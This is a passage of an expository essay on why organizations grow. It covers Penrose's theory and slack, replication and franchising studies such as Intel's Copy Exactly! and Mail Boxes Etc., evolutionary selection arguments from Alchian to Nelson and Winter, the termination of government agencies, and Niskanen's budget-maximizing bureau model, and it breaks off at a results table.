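All these tests concern the limit on growth and do not show that spare managerial services cause it. Cyert and March described another use for spare resources. They used the term "slack" for the resources an organization holds beyond what it needs to keep going at its present level. Penrose wrote as if everyone in a firm wanted to use this surplus profitably. In Cyert and March's account, departments want different things and never fully settle their differences, and slack limits the conflict by giving each of them something.

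The organization could therefore spend the 4,000 spare hours in the example on longer meetings, easier deadlines or a project that one department has always wanted. It could also use them to secure a truce like the one over the inspectors' daily visits. These uses would absorb the surplus by making work more comfortable, and the organization would stay the same size.

Slack can still lead to growth. Cyert and March had expected struggling firms to innovate most, because problems make people search for solutions. The evidence at the time did not support this, so they suggested that successful firms have the slack to pay for projects that a poorer firm would refuse. Pitelis contrasts this with Penrose's view that unused services also give managers a reason to innovate, provided that they want the profit. He expects firms with strong competitors and cooperative staff to turn their surplus into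 new products, and firms with weak competitors and quarrelling departments to spend it on reducing internal conflict. He concedes that these conditions are hard to measure.

Penrose attributed firms' failure to use their managers' spare hours to excessive caution or incompetence. She treated both as a shortage of entrepreneurial services, one more resource that a firm might lack. This makes her theory hard to refute, because any firm that fails to expand can be said to lack enterprise. A fair test would have to include firms that did not grow, but Lockett and colleagues dropped the 2,129 Swedish firms that had not grown over the decade, a quarter of those that had existed throughout.

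### Planned expansions and unplanned pressure

Penrose would have rejected the idea that firms grow without a plan. In the early 1950s she argued with the economist Armen Alchian over biological models of the firm. Pattit and colleagues recount her objection that the models left out managers' decisions. People at Hercules did decide to build a plant for pine stumps, and they justified it with a forecast of rosin prices.

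Hercules repeatedly had more resources than it could use because a war ended, some of its production was efficient only on a large scale, and its chemists kept learning. In the language of optimization, practice amortizes a firm's present work, which frees managers to spend time on direct optimization, working out what to do next. They expand the firm deliberately, but in response to a surplus nobody planned. Hercules partly turned the search for new uses into a stored rule, with a policy of regularly reviewing its resources and asking, "What have we got to offer?"

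Whether this counts as power-seeking depends on how one defines the firm's purpose. Hercules acquired far more than it needed to supply explosives, but the new products served its purpose if that was to earn a profit. It gained some control over its markets, as several competitors gave up making nitrocellulose and Hercules came to buy about 40 percent of the country's supply of cotton linters for chemical use. But its customers could often threaten to make their own materials, which kept its margins low. Penrose described its management as "product-minded" and not interested in expansion for its own sake, although she accepted that managers in general may also want power or simply enjoy the game. Whether managers pursue growth at their owners' expense is a separate dispute.

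Hercules's casein business shows how the pressure to expand can outlast a particular plan. Hercules acquired the business in 1931 along with a supplier to paper mills, which used casein, a milk product, to make paper. Imports eventually became much cheaper, and in 1953, after many years of poor results, Hercules stopped selling casein. By then it had built up an organization and a sales staff that it wanted to keep using, so it continued trying to develop a chemical substitute.

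## How do firms expand by copying their routines?

Hercules grew by finding new uses for the resources it had. A firm can also grow by doing the same thing in more places, as McDonald's does. A company that has opened fifty restaurants knows how to open another, so expanding takes less of its managers' time and Penrose's limit on growth is looser.

Firms can expand by setting up many similar outlets that run on the same routines, which management scholars call replication. Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski proposed a theory of it in "Replication as Strategy" (2001). Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, divides their account into two stages. The firm first learns from experience which features of its business are worth copying. It then stops experimenting and copies them as exactly as it can.

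### The Arrow core and the template

The Arrow core, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is Winter and Szulanski's term for ideal knowledge of what to copy. It is a full and correct list of the features that make the business work, together with the kinds of place where they will work. Bengtsson and Lindkvist, in *Replication*, connect it with resources that a firm can use repeatedly without wearing them out or running short. For example, a thousand restaurants can use the same frying time, though each needs its own fryer.

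No firm ever has a complete list of the reasons for its success. Suppose a hamburger restaurant next to a railway station is always full. Its owner cannot tell whether customers come for the food, the quick service or the location. If an identical restaurant in a suburb fails, the owner learns that the location probably mattered, but still knows little about the food. Firms therefore rely on a template, a working outlet they use as the model for the next one. Some reduce the template to a formula, with rules for choosing sites, standard operating procedures and a list of products.

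The two stages resemble amortized optimization, because the firm pays for its experiments once and then applies the result to each new site. If the experiments cost $3 million and planning each copy costs $50,000, a newcomer has to recover $3,050,000 from its first restaurant, beyond its running costs, while the established firm has to recover only $50,000 from its next one. The established firm can therefore open profitably in towns where a newcomer could not.

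### Why firms copy details they do not understand

In the mid-1980s the chipmaker Intel was starting to lose money because Japanese companies were better at manufacturing. Craig Barrett, a former chairman who once ran Intel's factories, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that the company had about six large plants, each run by a manager with absolute authority. The plants nominally used the same technology, but their equipment and recipes differed so much that it was almost impossible to move a product between them.

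Under a policy named Copy Exactly!, Intel makes all its factories the same. Barrett announced the policy to 21 senior manufacturing executives. When one asked whether they could vote on it, he agreed, but added, "I have 22 votes." The factories share even their paint and floor tiles, and engineers copied the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Szulanski says in INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer* that one new factory had a door leading nowhere, because the same door in the original led to another building.

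The door was useless, but Intel could not be sure which other details were useless too. Chip-making has many steps, and a small change in one can spoil the result of another. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, Intel uses identical wall paint to keep manufacturing defects down.

Changing an outlet's features by guesswork is risky. Suppose an outlet has 20 features, of which five are essential, but nobody knows which five. A manager who changes four features at random has only a 28 percent chance of leaving all the essential ones alone. Someone who knows the business will choose better, and some changes will be improvements. The estimate is more accurate for someone who has just bought into the business.

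Exact copying also makes faults easier to find. Szulanski describes a German chemical company that copied every process when it opened a plant in Thailand but still ran into trouble. Because the processes were identical, the company soon traced the problem to differences in the water. If its managers had also altered four processes, they would have had at least five possible causes to check.

Szulanski and Robert Jensen also studied Xerox's attempts to spread good practices among its European units over eight years. The first and third rounds succeeded and the second failed, although top management supported all three equally. Szulanski attributes the failure mainly to the lack of a working example. Three rounds are too few to rule out other explanations, but a working example does help to answer managers who insist that something cannot be done.

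### What franchising adds

Suppose a shop costs $200,000 to open and earns $50,000 a year. A chain that owns its shops and pays for new ones from profits needs four shops to fund one more each year, so it can grow by 25 percent a year. In a franchise, a local investor called the franchisee pays the $200,000, hires the staff and runs the shop. The company supplies the brand and the routines in return for an initial fee and continuing royalties. It needs little of its own money to expand, so it can grow as fast as it can find, train and supervise franchisees. Each franchisee also supplies a manager, which loosens Penrose's limit on growth.

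A franchisor must be able to explain a routine in order to sell it. Knott (2003), in *The organizational routines factor market paradox*, points out that franchise routines cannot be unspoken skills of the kind Nelson and Winter described, since strangers buy and learn them. Business strategy theorists had usually assumed that a routine stays valuable only if competitors find it hard to learn, so Knott finds it puzzling that franchise routines are both explicit and valuable.

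Franchisees may not follow the written instructions they are given. In *Putting strategy into action*, Friesl, Larty and Jacobs studied a UK-based franchise with 56 outlets. Its sales instructions included manuals, flow charts, letter templates and a list called the "Ten Commandments". In interviews with 20 franchisees and with headquarters staff, they found that these materials helped franchisees focus and coordinate their selling. But some franchisees had disengaged from the materials, which no longer shaped their work.

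### Do outlets that depart from the template fail?

In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) tested whether accurate copying helps an outlet survive. They used records of nearly 2,500 outlets of one American franchise, all opened between 1991 and 2001. The outlets sold office supplies, photocopying and other business services.

The franchisor recommended 12 standard products and the share of revenue that each should bring in, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's account of an early version of the study, the researchers measured departures from these recommendations by comparing each outlet's mix of revenue with the recommended one and by calculating how much of its revenue came from products not on the list.

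During the study, 111 outlets closed, or about one in 22, after an average of 3.4 years. An outlet one standard deviation further from the recommended mix was about twice as likely to fail, and the result for non-standard products was the same. Even at double the overall risk, or about one in 11, most outlets that departed this far from the template would still have stayed open.

An outlet in trouble may also start selling unusual products to attract customers, in which case the departure is a symptom of failure. The researchers adjusted for each outlet's size, past growth and nearby competitors, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They also had no cost data, so they could not tell which outlets were most profitable. An outlet can survive for years and pay its royalties on time while its owner earns little.

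### Networks that adapted too early

Mail Boxes Etc. expanded abroad by selling master licences, each giving the buyer the right to build a franchise network in one country. Szulanski and Jensen (2008), in *Growing through copying*, compared the licensees in 23 countries on how closely they followed the company's instructions and how fast their networks grew.

The instructions were a 52-week plan with 335 steps, and the average licensee followed about half of them. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* reports that following another 33 steps, a tenth of the plan, was associated with 20 more stores over eight years, and following the entire plan instead of half was associated with 163 more. At 20 stores per tenth, the second half would have added only about 100, so the larger estimate seems to assume that the last steps bring more growth than the earlier ones.

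The licensee for Austria thought the country was too different from the United States for the plan to work. He looked for more educated franchisees who could innovate, but they wanted higher returns than the business produced, and the network grew slowly. Canada's licensee also doubted that the American model suited his country, but he copied it exactly for four years before changing anything. By the time of the BYU report, Canada had the company's second-largest network.

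These two countries are only illustrations. A licensee may depart from the plan because the market really is difficult, and a capable licensee might be good at both following instructions and selling franchises. Even in this study, the benefit of copying disappeared after eight years, when adapting to local customers became more important.

Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, studied how a franchise transfers its know-how across borders. They define presumptive adaptation as changing a practice in ways that prevent anyone from using the original to diagnose problems. Such changes stalled the network's growth, while following the original practice closely led to very rapid growth. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, analysed 122 transfers within companies and found, contrary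 to their expectations, that adaptation made a practice harder to move to another country. The causation may be reversed here too, since managers have more reason to alter a practice that is proving hard to transfer.

### Fast growth and supervision

Replication reduces the work of planning a new outlet, but somebody still has to open it and supervise the existing ones. Ringov and co-authors examined the conflict between these two tasks in *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines*, using data on 2,444 outlets of an American franchise from 1991 to 2001. The franchisor divided the country among 72 area units, independent businesses that both sold new franchises and supervised existing ones. The researchers measured adherence by counting how many of 13 standard products and services an outlet offered each month.

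Adherence fell slightly when an area unit opened outlets faster. Each additional outlet opened in a month was associated with a drop of 0.0064 products per outlet, or about a quarter of a product in total across an average area of 41 outlets. The estimate implies a difference of less than a hundredth of a product per outlet between an area unit that opened 17 outlets in a year and one that opened three.

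A shop can offer photocopying and do it badly, so the count is a crude measure and may miss much of the harm. The chief executive of the restaurant chain Jack in the Box once warned, "You can kill a company by growing it too fast." The franchise data show some harm from fast growth, but nothing that severe.

Experience reduced the effect. Older outlets lost less, and so did outlets in areas where other shops had closed after departing from the standard products. Opening outlets at a steady pace rather than in bursts made the loss worse, perhaps because the pauses between bursts let an area unit concentrate on one job at a time. The conflict between opening outlets and supervising them resembles the Penrose effect.

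### The case for local adaptation

Szulanski advises firms to copy first and adapt once they have seen that the original works in the new place. He says that Starbucks began by imitating Italian coffee bars so closely that it played opera, had no seats and would not serve skimmed milk. It then changed the features that did not suit Americans.

Foss and Anna Jonsson found that IKEA combines these stages and keeps experimenting while it opens stores. It encourages employees to question proven solutions, and has internal units that pass on what they learn. The Arrow core can change as customers change, and a firm that has frozen its template may then be accurately copying something that no longer works. It could also fall into a competency trap, because its thousands of outlets practise only the old way.

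A template may not be necessary either. Baden-Fuller and Winter followed two organizations over time and concluded that copying by principles can sometimes be as fast and cheap as copying from a template, and produce results of similar quality. Winter helped create the theory of templates, so he had no obvious reason to look for this exception.

The best evidence against early adaptation comes from a narrow range of businesses. The American franchise in the survival study sold nearly the same services as Mail Boxes Etc., so both sets of results may describe one company. Photocopying is probably similar in most towns, but a company selling shampoo in India may need smaller, cheaper packets from the start, and would learn little from first failing to sell large ones.

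### Is a routine a replicator?

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, develop the comparison with two terms from the philosophy of biology. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene, and an interactor is something that carries replicators and deals with the outside world, such as an animal. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that routines are replicators and firms are their interactors.

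They adopt four conditions for replication. The original must help cause the copy, the two must be similar in relevant ways, the information that makes them similar must come from the original, and there must be two things where there was one. A restaurant modelled on a template meets all four. The new kitchen works like the old one because its staff learned from the old one, and the old kitchen still exists, so there are now two.

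Firms copy routines much less accurately than cells copy DNA. Cells typically make fewer than one error in a hundred million letters, whereas the average Mail Boxes Etc. licensee left out half the plan. A step in a business plan is not equivalent to a letter of DNA, but Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines are copied far less accurately than genes and have much shorter lifespans.

A firm can partly make up for this by returning to the template. Suppose each act of copying preserves 95 percent of an outlet's features. If every outlet copies the one opened before it, the tenth copy keeps only about 60 percent of the original's features, compared with 95 percent if it copies the original directly. Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, similarly argues that templates and specialist staff make copying more reliable within a firm or franchise. Employees who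 leave to start their own company have to rely on memory.

Returning to the template also changes how variation works. Hodgson and Knudsen note that routines vary through accident, experiment and design. A mistake in a gene passes to the next generation automatically, but when every new outlet copies the template, one outlet's improvement spreads only if someone at headquarters notices it and adds it to the template. Headquarters can then spread it everywhere at once, which has no equivalent in evolution by natural selection. Intel, for example, introduced approved changes at all its factories together.

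A gene is a stretch of DNA, while a routine, according to Hodgson and Knudsen, is carried by the habits of several people who prompt one another to act. They treat a routine as a capacity rather than the behaviour itself, since a firm that closes for the weekend still has its routines on Monday. But recruits learn these habits by watching what people do, so they can also pick up anything an experienced employee has added. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian.

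Some scholars doubt that there is anything stable to copy. Grandinetti reports that Martha Feldman prefers wind to genes as a metaphor for routines, because she sees routines as actions that keep changing. Grandinetti argues that a routine includes both the actions and the knowledge that guides them. The franchise studies partly support him, since thousands of shops offered recognizably the same products for eleven years. However, a list of products is easier to keep constant than the way people work, and the researchers did not observe the work.

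Comparing routines to genes helps describe what passes from one outlet to another, but it explains less well why a firm opens another outlet. Someone in the firm has to decide that copying the routines is worthwhile, while genes are copied without any such decision.

### Who decides to make another copy

Some firms plan their expansion centrally but run each site on stored rules. A cook who lifts the fries out when a timer rings does not need to know why someone at headquarters chose that time, or that people there have decided to open another hundred restaurants. Barrett imposed identical factories on managers who would lose authority, and he says the policy still "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to improve their own plants.

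A firm can also turn copying itself into a stored rule. The 335 steps at Mail Boxes Etc. were instructions for building a network of shops rather than running one shop. In the American franchise that Ringov and co-authors studied, area units received a percentage of each new franchisee's initial fee and of later royalties. The percentage was the same everywhere and did not change in eleven years. Headquarters had therefore decided once to reward expansion, and did not have to work out whether each town needed another shop.

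An area unit still had to choose sites, and its share of the royalties gave it a reason to avoid hopeless ones. But a new shop may earn money for the franchisor and the area unit while hurting an existing franchisee. Suppose royalties are 6 percent of sales, and a town's only shop sells $500,000 of services a year, which brings in $30,000 in royalties. If a second shop opens nearby and each then sells $400,000, the first franchisee loses a fifth of the shop's sales, while royalties rise to $48,000 and the franchisor and area unit have another initial fee to share.

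## Does survival favour organizations that expand?

Suppose some franchise chains reward their area units for each new shop, and these chains open more shops than the others. After a few decades, most shops in the trade would belong to these chains, even if their founders had copied the reward rule from an old contract without thinking about growth.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, applied this kind of reasoning to business in general. He argued that nobody can follow the advice to maximize profit when the future is uncertain, because each course of action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Under competition, firms that make a profit still stay in business and those that keep making losses close, whatever their managers intended. The profit need only be positive, so a mediocre firm can survive if its competitors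 are no better.

In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. These drivers were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations move to another road, drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed course.

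An industry can change in the same way. If wages rise, every manager may truthfully tell a researcher that their firm has not adjusted its workforce. But firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their competitors, and more of them survive. The average firm therefore comes to use less labour, and a survey of managers' intentions would not reveal the reason.

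A firm that survived for a good reason is hard to distinguish from one that was lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, about a dozen. A company that has lasted a century may have survived by chance, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many companies started out.

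Alchian thought that managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up or accounting ratio, rather than act at random. Copying also spares them decisions that others could blame them for. If the most visible successes are large firms, managers may copy the habits that made those firms large.

### Friedman's claim and Winter's objections

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used selection to defend the standard theory of the firm. Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximize profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Friedman accepted that managers do not make such calculations, but held that firms behave as if they did. A business whose habits happened to give the most profitable result would "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while the others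 would lose resources. According to the *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary approaches to strategy, Alchian had made the weaker claim that survivors are better than their actual competitors, who may all be far from the best possible.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 doctoral thesis. He recalls building simple models of an industry and finding that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru sets out the main ones in *Innovation and Organization*.

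Selection can act on firms' habits only if firms keep them long enough, and routines provide that continuity. Suppose two firms start with $1 million each and reinvest everything they earn. Each year a coin toss determines which firm follows a policy that earns 10 percent and which follows one that earns 6 percent. If each firm has ten good years and ten bad ones, both end with $4.64 million after two decades. Selection has not favoured the better policy, because neither firm kept to it.

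Competition also selects firms by what they do, and different rules can lead to the same action. If 20 percent happens to be the most profitable mark-up in its market, a shop that always adds 20 percent to its costs will do as well as a competitor that works out the best price every week. Competition would separate them only if the market changed and the change lasted long enough for the less flexible shop to fail.

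Selection can stall for other reasons too. A poor rule stays common if enough new firms keep arriving with it, and a good rule may lose its advantage because the firms that grow by using it can drive up the price of whatever they buy. Penrose objected in 1952 that firms respond to uncertainty by trying to change their surroundings, which makes it very hard for an economist to predict which will survive.

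### From profit to growth

Friedman's argument also assumes that profitable firms use their profits to expand. Nelson and Winter turned this assumption into an explicit mechanism. In their models, each firm follows its own decision rules and its profit pays for new capital, so firms with profitable routines come to own more of the industry. Firms also search for better methods. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* stresses that the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others, and uses simulations to follow this process instead of concentrating on where it might end.

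The replicator equation, a formula from mathematical biology, describes how shares change in such a process:

ds/dt = s(f − f̄),

where s is a firm's share of the industry's capital, f is its fitness, which here means the rate at which its capital grows, and f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by the firms' shares. A firm that grows more slowly than the average loses share even though it is growing.

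If two firms start with $1 million of capital each and reinvest annual returns of 10 and 6 percent, their combined capital initially grows by 8 percent a year. The first firm therefore gains share at an initial rate of 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.08), or one percentage point a year. After 20 years, it has about 68 percent of the combined capital.

Now add a third firm that also starts with $1 million. It earns only 8 percent, but its rule is to grow by 12 percent a year and borrow the difference. If lenders charge 5 percent interest, the three firms stand as follows after 20 years:

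| | Return on capital | Yearly growth | Capital | Debt | Owners' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 10% | 10% | $6.73m | none | $6.73m |
| Second firm | 6% | 6% | $3.21m | none | $3.21m |
| Third firm | 8% | 12% | $9.65m | $4.00m | $5.65m |

The third firm controls almost half of the total capital, although its owners are worse off than those of the first. In the equation, fitness means growth, and profit matters only as one way to fund it. A rule that favours growth can therefore spread without being the most profitable. The first firm could have grown faster by borrowing, but its rule was to spend only what it earned.

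Cheap credit makes this possible. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the third firm would still be the largest after 20 years, but by year 39 its debts would exceed its assets. An economist studying the industry in year 20 would conclude that selection favours aggressive borrowing, but would probably conclude the opposite in year 40.

### Growth at a competitor's expense

Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that Friedman's claim is not generally true when firms have market power. A firm with market power may give up some of its own profit to cost its profit-maximizing competitors even more, which makes it more likely to survive than they are.

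Producing too much can have this effect. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units they make. If each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If the first firm makes 40 units instead, the price falls to $30, and it earns $800 while its competitor earns $600. If the competitor then recalculates its most profitable output, it will cut back to 25 units and earn $625, and the first firm's profit will rise to $1,000. A fixed habit of overproducing therefore beats careful planning, provided that the other firm cuts back. If both firms habitually made 40 units, each would earn only $400.

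Spare resources may also help a firm survive. Tokumaru describes a simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximizing firms earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers stayed so close to the ideal size that they had little margin when demand changed unexpectedly. In a similar simulation, some firms pursued profit, some market share and some technical progress, and no type came to dominate. Both results come from models, and real firms pay for the slack they hold. But Witt's result suggests how selection could favour organizations that seek power in the wide sense, by holding more resources than their present task requires, even if no manager wanted the extra resources for their own sake.

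### How closely growth follows profit

Economists who have studied company records, including Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi, Angelo Secchi and Alex Coad, have generally found that a firm's profitability is a poor predictor of its later growth. In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) treat this partly as a measurement problem, because other influences can confound the effect of selection.

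More profitable firms do not always grow faster. A firm that earns 10 percent and pays half of it to its owners grows by 5 percent, more slowly than a firm that earns 6 percent and reinvests it all. A profitable firm may also lack the experienced managers it needs to expand, as Penrose argued. Some investments also fail. Dosi and Nelson, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, describe firms' decisions about investment, prices and production as full of trial and error, gross mistakes and unexpected successes.

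A weak link between profitability and growth can still matter over a long period. Suppose luck typically moves the yearly growth of the firms that earn 10 and 6 percent up or down by 20 percentage points. The difference in profitability then accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in yearly growth, and after 20 years the more profitable firm has about a 28 percent chance of being the smaller one. With a thousand firms of each kind, however, luck largely averages out, and the more profitable kind ends up with about 68 percent of the capital.

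This result holds only if the gap between the two kinds of firm lasts for all 20 years. If the less profitable firms imitate the others after five years, selection has little time to work.

### Are government agencies immortal?

Government agencies are not usually funded by profits, so success does not automatically give them money to expand. Selection could still favour large or growing agencies if they lasted longer than others. For a long time political scientists assumed that nearly all agencies last. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 and 1973, and found that only 27 of the original agencies, about 15 percent, had disappeared. He warned that "a population of immortals would gradually attain immense proportions".

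Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that agencies end much more often. Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created from 1946 onwards, 251 (59 percent) had ended by the close of 1997. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62.

Yearly rates make a better comparison because the two studies cover different periods. Kaufman's figures imply that about 0.3 percent of agencies ended each year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and 251 of them ended, which is a rate of 3.8 percent a year, roughly twelve times as high.

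Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. An agency founded in 1935 and abolished in 1950 would appear on neither of his lists, so his method missed many short-lived agencies. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to abolish.

Lewis, by contrast, defined termination broadly. He counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Lewis's agencies were all fairly young, so he could not test directly whether older ones were more durable. Kaufman's termination rate is probably too low for agencies in general, while Lewis's is too high as a measure of how often the government stops doing something.

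Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians have reasons to hesitate before ending an agency, since they cannot undo the decision and a replacement is expensive. The government closed some agencies in most years from 1946 to 1997, but it founded more than it closed, so the total rose steadily. The bureaucracy could therefore have expanded even if no single agency had grown.

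### Does size protect an agency?

The political scientist Theodore Lowi believed that an agency's resources help it survive. If he was right, agencies that expand should gradually outlast the rest.

Lewis's results give this idea little support. Agencies with their own line in the federal budget had an estimated 13 percent lower risk of ending in a given year. Among agencies with budget figures, doubling the initial budget was associated with about a 2 percent lower risk. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero.

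Politics had a much larger effect. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those that the executive branch set up alone. An agency's risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency began and the other party later controlled both. Wars raised the risk by about two and a half times, as presidents reorganized the government to fight them.

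In Britain, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Between 1989 and 2012, agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close than those that did well. An agency's survival seems to depend heavily on who founded it and who holds office now, and neither obviously favours agencies that expand.

However, Lewis measured budgets only at an agency's creation, so his results do not show whether later growth makes an agency safer. An agency that opens offices across the country may win defenders in Congress, but it may also become a bigger target for people who want to cut spending.

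Comparing the sizes of surviving and abolished agencies could easily mislead, because the survivors have had longer to grow. Suppose ten agencies start with 100 staff each and grow by 3 percent a year, and five of them close after 15 years for reasons unrelated to size. Those five would have about 156 staff when they closed, while the other five would have about 243 after 30 years.

An agency may also grow because others close. Before the 1994 election, Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department, the Geological Survey, the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service. After they won control of Congress, the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service ceased to be independent, and most of its staff and work went to the Geological Survey.

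## What follows if officials maximize their budgets?

Lewis found little sign that a large budget protects an agency from closure, but officials may want one for other reasons. In the 1960s, economists began to ask how government would work if officials pursued their own interests, as business owners do. *Administrative Bureaus with Standard Operating Procedures* (Makris, 2003) credits Gordon Tullock (1965) and Anthony Downs (1967) with the first big steps towards a theory. Downs thought that "climbers", who expect a bigger budget to help their careers, dominate an agency in its early years. William Niskanen, an economist and former policy analyst at the US Department of Defense, then produced the first formal model.

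### A total output for a total budget

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what officials might want from their jobs: salary, perks, public reputation, power, patronage, and an office that is easy to manage and to change. He argued that all of these rise with the total budget, so even an official who mainly wants to serve the public will try to increase it. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) reports that he qualified this claim for the last two in his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. There he argued that a larger office is not necessarily easier to manage, but that increasing any office's budget makes it easier.

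The model applies to a bureau, an organization funded by a grant or appropriation instead of by selling its output unit by unit. A shopper can choose how many loaves of bread to buy, but a legislature approves a whole year of policing for a single sum. Niskanen credited Tullock with the insight that this gives a bureau the same power as a monopolist who can offer customers all or nothing.

The sponsor, which funds the bureau, knows what the output is worth to it but not the least it could cost to produce. The head of the bureau knows both, and therefore seeks the largest budget that the sponsor would pay rather than go without the service, as long as it covers the cost of the promised output.

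### Niskanen's numbers

Niskanen's example does not name a product, so suppose that a city council is buying building inspections and that his figures are in dollars. If Q is the number of inspections,

value of one more inspection = 200 − Q,

average cost of an inspection = 75 + 0.25Q.

The most urgent inspection is worth almost $200, and the 200th is worth nothing. The average cost rises because the city has to offer higher pay to attract more inspectors.

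Competing private firms would carry out 100 inspections at $100 each, because the value of one more then equals its price. A bureau can do more inspections, up to the point where their total cost equals the most that the council would pay for them. The council would pay up to the sum of their values, which is 200Q − 0.5Q² for Q inspections, and their total cost is 75Q + 0.25Q². The two are equal when 125 = 0.75Q, so the official offers 166.7 inspections for a budget of $19,444.

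| | Private monopoly | Competing firms | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 50 | 100 | 166.7 |
| Total paid | $7,500 | $10,000 | $19,444 |
| Value of the last inspection | $150 | $100 | $33 |
| Buyers' surplus | $1,250 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Suppliers' surplus | $313 | $1,250 | $3,472 |
| Profit | $3,125 | $0 | $0 |

The bureau's last inspection is worth $33 and costs $158. About $117 of that cost is the inspection itself, and about $42 is the extra pay that all the other inspectors now receive. The bureau does too many inspections, even though nobody is idle or overcharging and an auditor would find no wasted resources.

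Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the inspections are worth to the council and what it pays for them. The first 100 inspections are worth $15,000 and cost $10,000, which would leave the council $5,000 better off. The remaining 66.7 are worth $4,444 but add $9,444 to the cost, which uses up the $5,000. The council would refuse these extra inspections if it could buy them separately, but it cannot get the first 100 without them. Inspectors receive $2,222 of the lost surplus as higher pay. The other $2,778 benefits no one, because the city has used labour that was worth more elsewhere.

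The inspectors therefore have a reason to support the bureau, and Niskanen expected suppliers to help officials promote demand for their services. If every inspection became $30 more valuable, the bureau would carry out 40 more and competing firms only 24 more, but the bureau would then stop growing. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, notes that the model explains the level of government spending, not its growth over time. Explaining steady growth requires adding something that keeps changing, such as rising demand or a gradual increase in officials' bargaining power.

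### When the budget contains waste

An official would prefer to offer 200 inspections because the council would pay up to $20,000 for them. But they would cost $25,000, so cost limits the budget. If demand is strong enough, the council's valuation limits the budget instead.

Suppose the most urgent inspection were worth $400 instead of $200. The council would then approve a budget of at most $80,000, for 400 inspections. The minimum cost of those inspections is $70,000, so $10,000 of the budget is what Niskanen called "fat". Offering more inspections would not bring in any more money, because the 401st is worth nothing to the council.

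Officials in these two situations would treat a cost saving differently. Suppose new software cuts the cost of each inspection by $10. In the original example, the official can use the saving to offer 180 inspections and get a budget of $19,800. When demand sets the limit, the budget stays at $80,000 and the waste rises to $14,000. Niskanen concluded that new bureaus would look hard for savings, while older ones and those with fast-growing demand would not care about them. An official with money to spare also has no reason to help an analyst find out what the work should cost.

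### Spare money or total budget

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, asks readers to choose between two jobs. In one, the official has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. In the other, the official has $1 million and no duties. The second job is clearly better, although its budget is only a tenth as large.

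Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made a similar point in 1974. They proposed that officials care about both a bureau's output and its discretionary budget, the part of the budget that exceeds the minimum cost of producing that output. This surplus is a form of slack, equivalent to profit in a business.

Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, accepted the criticism. He had another reason to change the model, which Earl Thompson had pointed out in a review of Niskanen's book. In the original version, a bureau wastes nothing until the value of its last unit of output falls to zero. Weimer (2013), one of Niskanen's students, recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that Niskanen was troubled that his theory implied most bureaus did their work at the lowest possible cost.

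In the revised model, officials value income and perquisites, such as free time, comfortable offices and other people's respect. Both depend on the bureau's output, Q, and its discretionary budget, B − C, where B is the budget and C the least cost. In simplified notation, the official maximizes

U = Q^β (B − C)^γ,

where β and γ measure how much output and spare money contribute to the official's rewards. With the original inspection figures, the best output for the official is

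Q = 166.7 × (β + γ) / (β + 2γ).

The results, to the nearest $100, are:

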